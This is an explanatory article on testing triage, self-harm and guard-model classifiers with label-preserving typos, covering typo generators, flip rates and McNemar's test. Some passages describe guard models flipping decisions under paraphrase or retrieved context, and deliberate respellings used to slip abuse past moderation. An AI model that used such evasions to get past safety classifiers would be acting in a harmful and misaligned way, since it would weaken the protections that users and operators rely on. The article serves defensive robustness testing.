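# Testing safety-critical text classifiers with typos: flipped decisions, failures and error costs

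## Safety-critical classifiers and the paired typo test

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a few fixed classes, such as "urgent" and "routine". Hospitals, online platforms and AI companies use classifiers to decide which texts a person should look at first and which ones a system should block. A paired typo test checks whether typing errors change these decisions. The tester adds a few typos that leave the text's meaning unchanged, runs the classifier on the original and the altered version, and compares the two decisions.

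Engineers call a system "safety-critical" only if its failure can do grave harm. In *Safety Critical Systems*, Knight lists loss of life, significant property damage and damage to the environment, and his examples include medical devices and flight control. IEEE's *Safety Critical* also applies the term to single functions and components, so it can cover a classifier that is one small part of a hospital's message system. Whether a classifier is safety-critical depends on what happens after its decision, and the same model could sort film reviews without endangering anyone.

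Patient messages are the best-documented case. Patients send their doctors more messages through web portals than staff can read promptly, so a classifier marks the urgent ones and staff open those first. Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) call the ordering of these messages a safety-critical task in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*. Clinicians do get to every message, within perhaps two or three business days, so the danger is that an urgent one waits too long. Typos are common in these messages, which *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) describes as short, informal and full of errors.

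A second use is detecting threats and self-harm in posts on a social network or a school's chat service. If the classifier overlooks a post, someone in danger may get no help. If it flags a joke, a moderator loses time and the author may face an unwelcome intervention. The third use is the guard model, a classifier that screens what users send to an AI system or what the system answers. If it overlooks a dangerous request, the request reaches the AI system, which may or may not refuse it. If it flags a harmless request, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, the user gets no answer.

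### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most classifiers first compute a score, a number that people often read as the probability that the text belongs to the dangerous class. The classifier flags the text if its score is at or above a set value, called the decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags a text that scores 0.62 but not one that scores 0.41.

The classifier can make two kinds of error. A miss, or false negative, is a dangerous or urgent text that it fails to flag. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless or routine text that it flags. The miss rate is the share of dangerous or urgent texts that it fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless or routine texts that it flags.

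The separate denominators matter a lot when hazards are rare. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tested triage tools on 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Physicians judged that 165 of the messages contained a hazard and 1,835 were harmless. The table gives the results for three of the tools and for an imaginary rule that never flags anything. The error and accuracy percentages are calculated from the study's counts.

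| Tool | Misses among 165 hazards | False alarms among 1,835 harmless messages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 5 (3.0%) | 1,665 (90.7%) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 112 (67.9%) | 252 (13.7%) | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 162 (98.2%) | 10 (0.5%) | 91.4% |
| Never flag | 165 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 91.8% |

If the main concern is missed hazards, accuracy (the share of all decisions that are right) ranks these tools almost exactly backwards. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only three of 165 hazards but still made the right decision on more than nine in ten messages. Both language models were prompted to err toward escalation, and their makers have since released newer models. The logistic regression also performed poorly, flagging nine in ten harmless messages.

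Some of the difference between tools comes from the threshold alone. Basu and colleagues ran one controller, a program that weighs the probabilities of several kinds of hazard, at two settings. It flagged 10 of the 2,000 messages and missed 161 hazards at one setting, and flagged 1,828 and missed 11 at the other. They attributed the difference to how the threshold was calibrated, because the controller's ability to tell hazards from harmless messages was the same at both settings. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

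### One message, typed twice

Suppose a patient writes: "Chest tightness since this morning, should I go to the ER?" The message is urgent. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 gives it a score of 0.62 and flags it, and a nurse reads it within minutes. Now suppose that the patient types "Chest tigthness since this mornign" and leaves the rest unchanged. The score drops to 0.41. The classifier does not flag the message, which then waits with the refill requests. (The numbers are invented, for illustration.)

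A typo can change a classifier's decision because the program may not treat the two spellings as the same word, although any nurse would. A classifier that works from word counts has no entry for "tigthness" unless the same typo appeared in its training data. A language model splits text into fragments before processing it, and the misspelled word produces different fragments from the correct one.

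The original message and its altered version form a pair. The alteration is a perturbation, a small controlled change to an input. This perturbation is label-preserving, meaning that it doesn't change the correct decision, because the message is just as urgent with the typos as without them. The pair is a flip because the classifier made different decisions on the two versions.

Whether a pair flips depends on the threshold as well as on the typos. The score in the example fell by 0.21, but a fall of the same size from 0.95 to 0.74 would not have changed the decision. The fall in the example would not have changed it at a threshold of 0.4 either, because the classifier would flag both versions. At a threshold of 0.65 there is also no flip, but the classifier misses the urgent message both times, and a tester who looks only for flips will overlook this error.

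### The steps of the test

A full test repeats this comparison over many messages.

1. Choose the inputs. They should resemble the texts that the classifier will meet in use, and they should include enough dangerous ones. At the hazard rate that Basu and colleagues found, a random sample of 200 messages would hold only about 16 hazards, too few to say much about misses. A tester will usually have to add more on purpose.

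2. Perturb each input with typing errors that preserve the right answer. Software can generate these in bulk, but a slip that changes a dose or deletes a "not" alters the meaning, and the pair then tests something else.

3. Run both versions through the same classifier with the same threshold and settings. Language models can vary from one run to the next on identical text, so the tester has to rule out that source of change, for instance by running the original twice.

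4. Compare the two decisions and record each flip. The share of pairs that flip is the flip rate.

5. Check the right answer. Someone competent has to say whether the message really was urgent, and competent people disagree. Gatto and colleagues point out that clinicians differ by specialty, experience and region in what they count as urgent. Basu and colleagues had three physicians label every message independently, settled disagreements by majority vote and sent what remained to a senior physician.

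6. Classify the change. A harmful flip goes from a right decision on the original to a wrong one on the perturbed version, as in the chest-tightness example. A correcting flip goes from wrong to right. A stable error is a pair on which both decisions are the same and both are wrong. In all other pairs the classifier was right twice.

7. Judge the total against a pass mark, a limit on flips or errors that the tester fixed beforehand. The pass mark is a different number from the decision threshold, which applies to one score at a time; the pass mark applies to the whole set of results.

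Commercial software already automates much of this. *Perturbations*, a page in the manual of the testing tool H2O Eval Studio, describes how the tool alters prompts, links each altered prompt to its original and reports a flip whenever a metric crosses its threshold in either direction. In the manual's example, a hallucination metric rises from 0.3 to 0.8, crossing a threshold of 0.75. The tool can add keyboard typos, but it can also replace words with their antonyms. An antonym will often change the right answer, so a flip after such a replacement may be correct.

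The comparison in step 4 needs only decisions, so it works even with tools that don't return scores. The language models in the Medicaid study, for example, returned only a hazard flag. With such a tool, the tester can count flips but can't see how close the other pairs came to flipping.

### Where the idea comes from

The logic of the paired comparison is older than language models. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) used it to test programs whose correct output nobody knows. One example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is impractical for a person to check that the path is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x. The tester can therefore run the program again with the endpoints swapped, and if the two distances differ, something is wrong.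 They planted an error in such a program and showed that the reversed query, together with queries for two legs of the route, could expose it.

Chen and colleagues also used passed tests to create new ones, on the assumption that the program still contained faults. Testers had tended to set a test aside once the program passed it. A typo test likewise starts with a message that the classifier got right and checks whether the classifier makes the same decision on a copy with typos.

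*Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of a function over several inputs and their outputs; the original input belongs to the source test case, and the input derived from it belongs to the follow-up test case. In a typo test, the relation is that the two decisions must be equal. Equal decisions can still both be wrong, since a classifier can miss both versions of an urgent message, just as a shortest-path program can return the same wrong distance in both directions.

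Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied the method to language models with CheckList, a procedure and software tool for testing specific behaviours. In one type of test, the invariance test, the tester changes the input in ways that should not affect the correct label and expects the prediction to stay the same. For typos, they swapped one character with its neighbour, so that "thanks" became "thakns". On tweets addressed to airlines, this single swap changed the predictions of five sentiment classifiers in between 3.8% and 10.4% of cases. Three of the classifiers were commercial products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

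Invariance tests work on unlabelled text, so a tester can run thousands of pairs without paying anyone to label them. But the results don't separate harmful flips from correcting ones, and they leave out stable errors. Steps 5 and 6 recover that information, and they are hard to do without when testing a safety-critical classifier.

The typo test then moved into general benchmarks. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, described a platform that perturbs examples, at first mostly with typographical errors and local paraphrases, and measures whether predictions change. Hate speech detection was one of its four initial tasks. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, built perturbations into HELM, a benchmark on which they compared 30 language models. They used mild, natural changes, such as common misspellings and altered capitalisation.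 They scored each model by its worst result across the versions of an input rather than by counting flips, so a failure on one version counts as a failure on that input. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) applies the paired comparison to vision-language models. It perturbs the input images with crops, rotations and similar changes, and again measures how often the answer differs from the original one.

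### Why accuracy on clean text is not enough

A classifier's accuracy is some guide to how well it will cope with typos, but it doesn't replace a typo test. Across HELM's tasks, Liang and colleagues found strong correlations between accuracy and robustness, but also exceptions, some of them large. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering task, the third most accurate model fell from 72.6% to 38.9% once they added the perturbations.

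In CheckList, Ribeiro and colleagues tested two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on deciding whether two questions are duplicates. Their accuracies were 91.1% and 91.3%, too close to be a reason for choosing one over the other. After a one-character typo, BERT changed its answer in 18.2% of cases and RoBERTa in 12.0%. If BERT was about as accurate on the questions in the typo test as on the rest, it got about 8.9% of them wrong before the typos were added. Typos could have corrected at most that many answers, so at least about 9.3 of the 18.2 percentage points must be right answers that turned wrong.

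Testing on rougher text without pairs does not show the effect of typos either. Basu and colleagues also tried their tools on 41 scenarios scripted by physicians. GPT-5.5 caught 85% of the hazards in the scripted scenarios and 32% in the real messages; Claude Opus 4.7 caught 82% and 30%. The patients' informal writing may explain part of the fall, but the two sets also differed in their mix of hazards, in length and in how often the writer used abbreviations, which were more common in the scripted set. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the fall is due to spelling. A paired test isolates that effect because the typos are the only difference between the two texts.

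Even when accuracy is measured on the same messages before and after typos are added, it can stay the same while the classifier's decisions change. If typos in 1,000 messages cause 50 new misses and happen to remove 50 false alarms, accuracy is identical in both runs. But the classifier has changed its decision on 100 messages, and 50 patients whose urgent messages it would have flagged are now waiting in the ordinary queue.

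## Making typo variants that keep the right answer

A tester who needs thousands of pairs will use a program that applies simple operations to each original to produce a typo variant, the perturbed half of the pair. The table shows the common operations applied to the message about chest tightness.

| Operation | What it imitates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A key that did not register | Chest tighness |
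| Insertion | A finger that also hits the next key, or holds a key too long | this mornming; cheest |
| Replacement by a neighbouring key | A finger that lands one key off | Chesr tightness |
| Swap of adjacent letters | Two fingers that strike in the wrong order | Chest tigthness |
| Spacing | A missed or mistimed space bar | sincethis morning; thi smorning |
| Capitals | Caps lock, or a writer who never uses shift | CHEST TIGHTNESS SINCE THIS MORNING |
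| Scanning error | Software that misreads letter shapes on a scanned page | this moming |

Two programs with the same list of operations can still produce different typos. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents MulTypo, a typo generator for twelve languages that uses the first four operations. MulTypo replaces a letter only with one directly to its left or right on the keyboard, because earlier research found that sideways slips were more common. It swaps two letters only if a touch typist would use different hands for them. It could therefore turn "tightness" into "tigthness" by swapping h (right hand) and t (left hand), but it could not swap n and k to make the "thakns" in CheckList's typo test, because the right hand types both.

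*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) introduces HIVE, a collection of operations for dictated and typed text. Its six keyboard operations include doubling a letter ("papper" for "paper"), missing a space ("aweek") and, as a control, substituting a random letter. H2O Eval Studio, according to its manual page *Perturbations*, can also imitate scanning errors, add stray commas and exchange y and z, which are swapped between English and German keyboards. Its deletion operation replaces the letter with an "X", whereas a missed keystroke would leave the letter out. Testers should therefore read some of the output before relying on an operation's name.

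A simple rule can put any message in capitals, with no random choices. *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real World Noise* gives the example "BOOK A FLIGHT FROM SAN JOSE TO NYC".

### How many typos, and where

The number of errors per message is the most important setting, and programs measure it in different units. MulTypo takes a share of words, while H2O Eval Studio takes a percentage of characters. If each character has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 41% of five-letter words will contain at least one error (1 − 0.9⁵). HIVE has separate settings for the number of words to edit and the number of edits in each. Hu and colleagues found that concentrating edits in fewer words did more damage, with three edits in each of 20% of the words doing about twice as much as one edit in each of 50%.

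MulTypo multiplies the typo rate by the number of words and rounds to the nearest whole number, so short messages can end up with no typos. At a rate of 10%, the eleven-word message about chest tightness gets one typo, but a four-word message such as "Dad can't breathe properly" gets none, because 0.4 rounds down to zero. The original and its variant are then identical, so the classifier passes without being tested on a typo. Urgent messages may well be short, so a tester should set a minimum of one typo per message.

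The next choice is whether to place typos at random or in keywords. MulTypo picks words at random, with probability proportional to the square root of their length, so longer words are more likely to be chosen. Under that rule, a single typo in the chest-tightness message has roughly a one-in-four chance of landing in "chest" or "tightness", the two words that make the message urgent. Keyword placement deliberately puts the typo in such words. It finds weaknesses with fewer pairs, but its flip rate overstates how often ordinary typos would change a decision, so a tester who uses both methods should report their flip rates separately.

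MulTypo looks up which letters are neighbours in a database of keyboard layouts. Adding a language requires specifying its layout and typing conventions by hand. The method doesn't cover Chinese, which people usually type by spelling out the sound and picking a character from a list. It also doesn't cover touchscreens, a serious gap for patient messages and social media posts, which people often write on phones.

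Finally, the random seed is a number that fixes the program's random choices, so the same seed always gives the same typos. Without a recorded seed, nobody can later reproduce a flip or test two classifiers on the same variants. Hu and colleagues derive the seed for keyboard errors from each test item's identifier. A tester can also use several seeds to get different variants of one message, since a classifier may handle one typo correctly but fail on another.

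### What the classifier receives

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The language model receives only a number for each token. A common word often has its own token, but the tokenizer usually has to split a misspelt word into several. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly", which is a single token until an extra s splits it into "ass" and "sembly". "Sembly" is so rare in ordinary text that a model may have learned little about it.

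A typo's effect depends on the tokenizer. *TokSuite* (2025) compares how several tokenizers handle "doctro" for "doctor". The tokenizer of the multilingual model mBERT has a token for "doctor" but splits the misspelling into "doc" and "tro". Another tokenizer, Comma, already splits the correct spelling into "do" and "ctor". *TokSuite* found that tokenizers with whole-word tokens tended to be more vulnerable to typos, because one wrong character replaces a familiar token with unfamiliar pieces. Two classifiers with similar accuracy may therefore react differently to the same typo.

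Hu and colleagues measured how this fragmentation affects accuracy in five open language models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on maths problems, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions. For each pair of original and perturbed questions, they computed the share of the original's tokens that remained and the share of the perturbed question's tokens that were new. Across 18 perturbation operations, the share of tokens that remained had a correlation of 0.79 with the change in accuracy (a perfect straight-line relation would give 1), while the share of new tokens had a correlation of only −0.28. Compressing a spoken question into textbook form left 52.1% of the tokens intact and lowered accuracy by 15.3 percentage points. Substituting words that sound alike left 99% intact and had almost no effect on accuracy.

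The keyboard operations reduced accuracy less than the compression did, but their effects varied. In relative terms, accuracy fell by 5.9% when letters were replaced with random ones, 5.0% when they were replaced with neighbouring keys, 2.8% with swaps, 2.1% with an extra neighbouring letter, 1.4% with doubled letters and 0.9% with missed spaces. The four mildest operations keep every original letter in the text. A test that only swaps letters, as CheckList's does, may therefore make a classifier look more robust than a test that replaces them would.

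The number of errors also mattered. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 12% of words contained an error, then fell steeply. When every word contained one, accuracy on school maths problems dropped by more than 30 points in the worst cases.

Token survival can't be the whole explanation, because swaps did less damage than replacements even though "doctro" destroys the token for "doctor" as thoroughly as "doxtor" does. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions still gave sensible answers when text was cut into single characters, while base models, which had only learned to continue text, produced incoherent output. Unusual tokens alone therefore don't make an instruction-trained model fail, apparently because it can recover the word from its pieces.

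Reasoning also seems to help. Hu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 164 maths problems, with and without step-by-step thinking. Randomly replacing letters lowered its score by 7.3 percentage points without thinking and had no measurable effect with it. None of these experiments used a triage system or a guard model, so they offer reasons a decision might flip but no basis for predicting how often. The closest task in Zhao and colleagues' study is deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and the Qwen models' scores on it barely changed when 10% of words had typos.

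### Synthetic typos and real ones

In *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) distinguish natural misspellings, which occur in real texts, from synthetic ones, which a program generates. Hybrid misspellings fall between the two, since they are errors people have made that a tester inserts into otherwise correct sentences. Synthetic typos are easy to generate and control, but a classifier's flip rate on them indicates its performance in use only if they resemble the typos in its real input.

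How often people mistype depends on who is typing. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018), a study of 168,000 volunteers, found that faster typists generally make fewer errors, and that slower typists are especially prone to typing a wrong letter in place of the right one. No single typo rate will therefore suit every hospital or platform, and the best estimate comes from a sample of the messages the classifier receives. The rates in published tests were not estimated this way. Zhao and colleagues tested typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70% of words, and their human judges found the sentences less natural as the rate rose.

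Typing studies also give some evidence of which errors are common. MulTypo chooses an insertion 15.25% of the time and each of its other three operations 28.25% of the time. Zhao and colleagues based the lower insertion figure on Baba and Suzuki's 2012 study of keystroke logs; the equal shares for the other operations look like a simplification. MulTypo never changes the first letter of a word and favours later positions, because errors at the start of words are rare. For replacements, Grudin (1983) tabulated the wrong letters typists struck for each intended letter, using text transcribed by experts and a practice exercise by about 70 beginners. A tester could draw wrong letters from such a table instead of giving both neighbours the same chance. Grudin also cautioned that such tables leave out the surrounding letters, which often reveal why a slip happened.

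These refinements make the typos look more human. Zhao and colleagues showed people 15 sentences with MulTypo's errors and 15 with errors from a cruder program that did not account for keyboard layout. On average, English raters judged 10 of the MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the others. MulTypo did significantly better in eleven of the twelve languages, the exception being Arabic, where there was no significant difference.

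Typos that look natural may still be easier for a model to handle than real ones. Zhao and colleagues also inserted real errors from Wikipedia's edit history and tested one small model, Gemma 3 4B, on five tasks at three typo rates. In 13 of the 15 comparisons, the model scored higher with MulTypo's errors than with the real ones. The gap was largest in maths at the 70% rate, where the model scored 38.8 with MulTypo's typos and 16.4 with Wikipedia's. MulTypo's typos may be too easy, but some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, so part of the gap may come from questions whose correct answer had changed.

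Phone autocorrect often turns a typo into a correctly spelt word that the writer did not intend. Random letter changes seldom produce such words, so a tester who wants to cover text typed on phones will need real examples of autocorrect errors.

Some misspellings are deliberate. *NoisyHate*, by Ye, Le and Lee, collects respellings that people wrote online, largely to get abusive words past automatic moderation. Unlike accidental typos, these respellings target the abusive word and leave the rest of the sentence alone, and they must stay readable for the insult to work. Such a set tests a moderation classifier on spellings that a keyboard simulator would rarely generate. It doesn't estimate how the classifier handles accidental typos, and it is of little use for testing a triage system, because patients have no reason to hide their symptoms.

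### What "label-preserving" means

The label of a text x is the correct decision on it, written c(x). A perturbation that turns x into x′ is label-preserving if c(x′) = c(x). The correct decision on x′ is the one a competent person would make from x′ alone, because the classifier also sees only x′.

Keeping the right answer is a weaker requirement than keeping the meaning. If a message reports chest tightness and a typo turns "since this morning" into "since this mooring", the phrase no longer makes literal sense, but the message is still urgent. But a very small spelling change can also reverse the correct decision.

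A one-letter typo can change the correct label. "The bleeding has not stopped" is urgent, but if "not" becomes "now", the message reports that the bleeding has stopped, and a nurse could reasonably leave it for later. MulTypo would never make this replacement, because t and w are not neighbours on the keyboard, but a program that picks letters at random could.

"Hypotension" means low blood pressure and "hypertension" means high blood pressure. Swapping them always changes the meaning, but the rest of the message determines whether the label changes too. "I fainted twice today, hypotension again" is urgent with either word, because of the fainting. A patient who asks "My hypotension is back, should I take an extra blood pressure tablet?" may be about to lower a pressure that is already too low. With "hypertension", the same question is probably less pressing. The tester therefore needs a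 clinician to judge each message, since a rule about the two words can't determine the label.

Typos in doses are more likely to change the right answer. "I took 5.0 mg of warfarin last night, as usual" describes an ordinary dose of a blood thinner. If a program deletes the decimal point, the dose becomes 50 mg, ten times as much, and the message becomes urgent despite the words "as usual". An operation that strips punctuation can corrupt every decimal number in a test set this way.

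The last case is text so garbled that a nurse cannot tell what the patient wrote. Readers tolerate a lot of garbling, and Sperduti and Moreo report that they cope well even with words whose inner letters are in random order. When a message is unreadable, the correct decision depends on the hospital's rule for such messages, which might be to flag them all or to ask the patient to write again. An unreadable variant of an urgent message keeps its label only if the rule is to flag it.

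Test software doesn't ensure that variants keep the right answer. H2O Eval Studio's antonym replacement could turn "my breathing is getting worse" into "my breathing is getting better". Another operation adds false information in a plausible context; the manual's example turns the painter Frida Kahlo into a sculptor. The software reports every flip as a robustness problem, even if the new decision is correct. These operations are useful for other tests, such as checking that a classifier reacts when the meaning changes, but their results don't belong in a typo flip rate.

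### Checking the variants

The check closest to the definition is to have people label the variants without seeing the originals. If they mark "The bleeding has now stopped" as routine, the pair is not label-preserving. The check also reveals variants that people can't read. It is expensive, and it doesn't separate the effect of typos from ordinary disagreement, because a second nurse might have labelled even the clean message differently. The tester can measure that disagreement by having the same people label some clean messages, or reduce it by restricting the test to cases where physicians' judgment is stable. Readers also correct misspellings without noticing them, so someone who skims may approve a variant that a careful reader would label differently.

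The tester can instead show people the clean and altered texts side by side and ask whether both call for the same decision. This makes small changes, such as "now" for "not", easy to spot. But a person who has just read the clean sentence can decode almost any misspelling of it, so this check may let through variants that nobody could have read without the original.

A language model can act as judge at much lower cost. Hu and colleagues asked one whether a rewritten question had the same facts, quantities, relationships and conditions as the original. Their prompt told it to answer no if, for example, "have" had become "do not have". The judge accepted between 73% and 94% of the rewritten spoken questions, depending on the kind of rewriting. The researchers then read 20 accepted questions that a model had answered correctly in written form but wrongly in spoken form. In three of them, the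 meaning had changed. This sample probably overstates the judge's overall error rate, because altered questions are more likely to turn up among wrong answers. But these are the cases that matter in a flip test, where an undetected change of meaning looks like a classifier failure. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, had also done most of the rewriting, so it may have repeated its own misreadings. A judge related to the classifier under test could likewise misread the same typos.

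A program can prevent bad variants, rather than detect them afterwards, by skipping every word on a protected list. For a clinical test, the list should include negations, drug names, doses and units. MulTypo has such a list for numbers, and HIVE also protects numbers, but neither list would protect "not" or units. Because m and n are neighbouring keys, a program that may change first letters can turn "mg" into "ng", a unit a million times smaller.

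Lists can also protect too much. MulTypo skips any word that contains an entry on its list, even when the entry is just a string of letters inside an unrelated word. The English list includes "ten" and "one", so MulTypo never puts a typo in "hypotension", "hypertension" or "alone". A test of a self-harm classifier would therefore never include a misspelling of "alone". A list that deliberately protects every drug name has a similar drawback, because the test can't measure how the classifier handles misspelt drug names, which are surely common in patients' messages.

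A list also checks only the original word. "There is now bleeding" contains no negation, but deleting one letter gives "There is no bleeding". To catch this, the program has to check its output and reject any edit that produces another real word. HIVE's specification requires most of its keyboard operations to produce non-words. Rejecting real words means the test leaves out typos that spell one, which people and autocorrect do produce.

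Each check misses different errors, so it makes sense to combine them. The program can apply the lists and the non-word rule as it generates the variants, and a language model can then screen all the pairs. People can label the variants in the pairs where the decision flipped, plus a random sample of those where it did not. The sample is necessary because a typo can change the correct answer without changing the classifier's decision. Such a pair looks like a pass even though at least one of the two decisions is wrong.

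## Counting flipped decisions

After running the classifier on every pair, the tester has two decisions for each message and, with some tools, two scores. The same results can give very different flip rates, depending on what the tester counts and which total they divide by.

### Scores, decisions and metrics

Typos often move a classifier's score a little, but the pair flips only if the score crosses the decision threshold. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested guard models on paraphrases rather than typos. Unlike in the chest-tightness example, a high score there means that a text is probably safe, and the models flag anything below 0.5. Rewording one refusal lowered its score from 0.98 to 0.41, which flipped the decision. Rewording "That's a great point" as "Boom! That's the truth" lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.61, but both versions still passed as safe.

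H2O Eval Studio counts the times a metric crosses its set threshold, which its manual page *Perturbations* calls metric flips. A metric flip is a flipped decision only if the metric is the classifier's score and the threshold is the decision threshold. The manual's example uses a metric that measures hallucination in a language model's answer. When that metric crosses its threshold, the answer has become worse, but no triage system or guard model has changed its decision. Readers of a report of "flips" from such a tool should check which metric crossed which threshold.

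### The formulas

Let d(x) be the classifier's decision on a text x, and c(x) the correct decision, as before. A pair flips if d(x) ≠ d(x′). The flip is harmful if d(x) = c(x) but d(x′) ≠ c(x′). The three basic rates are:

- Flip rate = pairs that flip ÷ all pairs
- Harmful-flip rate = pairs with a harmful flip ÷ all pairs
- Any-flip rate = originals with at least one flipped variant ÷ all originals

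If each original has only one variant, the any-flip rate equals the flip rate. Only the harmful-flip rate requires knowing the correct decisions.

A flip rate can expose a serious fault even without labels. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) describes a test that moved the option names "yes" and "no" to different definitions. A model that followed the definitions would have adjusted its answers, but Laya tended to follow the names. Its flip rate was 76.9%, compared with 6.5% when the names were neutral. Laya's accuracy with the original names did not reveal this fault.

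### A worked example

Suppose a hospital tests a triage classifier on 1,000 messages, 100 of them urgent, with one typo variant of each. On the clean text, the classifier catches 95 urgent messages and misses 5. It flags 45 of the 900 routine messages and passes the other 855. With typos, 9 of the 95 caught messages become misses, and the classifier catches 1 of the 5 it had missed. Among the routine messages, 12 of the 855 become false alarms and 20 of the 45 false alarms disappear. (These numbers are also invented.)

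| | Urgent (100) | Routine (900) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 86 | 843 | 929 |
| Harmful flips | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Correcting flips | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Stable errors | 4 | 25 | 29 |
| Errors on clean text | 5 misses | 45 false alarms | 50 |
| Errors with typos | 13 misses | 37 false alarms | 50 |

There are 42 flips, so the flip rate is 4.2%, and the harmful-flip rate is 2.1%. Accuracy is 95.0% in both runs, but misses rose from 5 to 13 and false alarms fell from 45 to 37. Whether the second run is worse overall depends on the costs of misses and false alarms. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024) describes a testing library that measures robustness only by the change in performance, except in open-ended text generation. If performance meant accuracy, that change would be zero here, and the library would not reveal the shift from false alarms to misses.

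The overall flip rate also depends on the mix of urgent and routine messages. In the example, 10% of urgent messages flip but only 3.6% of routine ones. If the tester had added urgent messages until they made up half of the set, the same classifier would have had a flip rate of about 6.8%. A test set with extra urgent messages is useful for studying misses, but its overall flip rate doesn't apply to the hospital's ordinary mail. The simplest remedy is to report separate flip rates for urgent and routine messages.

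The 9 new misses are 0.9% of all pairs, 9% of urgent messages and 9.5% of the urgent messages that the classifier caught on clean text. The last figure is the best guide to how often typos undo a correct catch. It also prevents a poor classifier from looking robust just because it made few correct catches that typos could undo. In the Medicaid study, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only three of 165 hazards, so typos could have caused at most three new misses. That would be 1.8% of the hazards, but 100% of those it had caught.

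She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested whether guard models change their decisions when an AI system adds retrieved documents to a user's request as background information. They called harmful flips negative and correcting flips positive. Their negative flip ratio divides the number of harmful flips by yet another denominator, the total number of flips, so it measures the direction of the flips but not how common they are. In the triage example, the ratio is 50% overall and 90% among urgent messages.

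If every input in a test is dangerous, these two measures together give the change in the miss rate:

rise in miss rate = flip rate × (2 × negative flip ratio − 1)

For the urgent messages, the formula gives 10% × (2 × 0.9 − 1), or 8 percentage points, which matches the rise from 5 to 13 misses in 100. She and her colleagues found that Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, flipped its decision on 24% of harmful requests, and 90% of those flips were negative, so the formula gives a rise of about 19 points in its miss rate. When they told the guard models to ignore retrieved documents, the flip rate fell for three of the five models screening requests, but the negative flip ratio rose for four of the five. A tester who reported only one of the two numbers could therefore describe the same change as an improvement or a setback, depending on which one.

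They also estimated the direction of flips without labelling a whole test set. For guard models that screen an AI system's answers, they had 54,179 unlabelled answers to harmful requests, so they labelled a random sample of 30 flips per model. GPT-oss-20B's decision flipped in about 15% of cases, and 73% of its sampled flips were harmful, which suggests a harmful-flip rate of about 11%. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 30 labels, and labelling only the flips doesn't measure stable errors.

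### McNemar's test

Typos caused 9 harmful flips and 1 correcting flip, which suggests that they push urgent messages toward misses. But with only ten flips, chance alone could produce an uneven split. McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if harmful and correcting flips were equally likely.

The test uses only the pairs that flipped. If both directions are equally likely, each flip is like a fair coin toss. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 equally likely ways, and 11 of these have at least nine harmful flips (ten with exactly nine, and one with all ten). Equally lopsided splits in the other direction would be just as surprising, so the tester doubles 11/1,024 to get a p-value of about 0.02. This is below 0.05, the customary limit for statistical significance.

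Across all 1,000 messages, there are 21 harmful and 21 correcting flips. The split is even, so the p-value is 1 and the test finds no difference in the number of errors before and after the typos. The typos still affected the classifier, changing 42 decisions. Among routine messages, the split of 12 harmful to 20 correcting flips gives a p-value of about 0.22, so the apparent fall in false alarms could easily be chance.

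*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) traces the test to Quinn McNemar in 1947 and cites Dietterich's 1998 finding that it is preferable to an ordinary comparison of two proportions. The ordinary comparison ignores the fact that both runs used the same messages and treats them as separate groups, so a simple version gives a p-value of about 0.05 for 5 and 13 misses in 100.

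The test has versions for small and large samples. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact coin-toss calculation for fewer than 25 flips and an approximation for 25 or more. The approximation starts from (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c), where b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction. For the routine messages this is 49/32, or 1.53, which again gives a p-value of about 0.22. Because the exact calculation tends to give p-values that are too high, *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) uses the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. This would lower the p-value for urgent messages from 0.021 to 0.012, but it doesn't guarantee that false positives stay within the stated limit.

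The number of unflipped pairs does not affect the p-value. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which a new method corrects 8 errors and introduces 1 among 20 cases. The calculation leaves out the other 11 cases, so the p-value would still be about 0.04 if there were 11,000 of them. A small p-value therefore shows that flips favour one direction but not how common they are, so the tester also has to report the flip rates.

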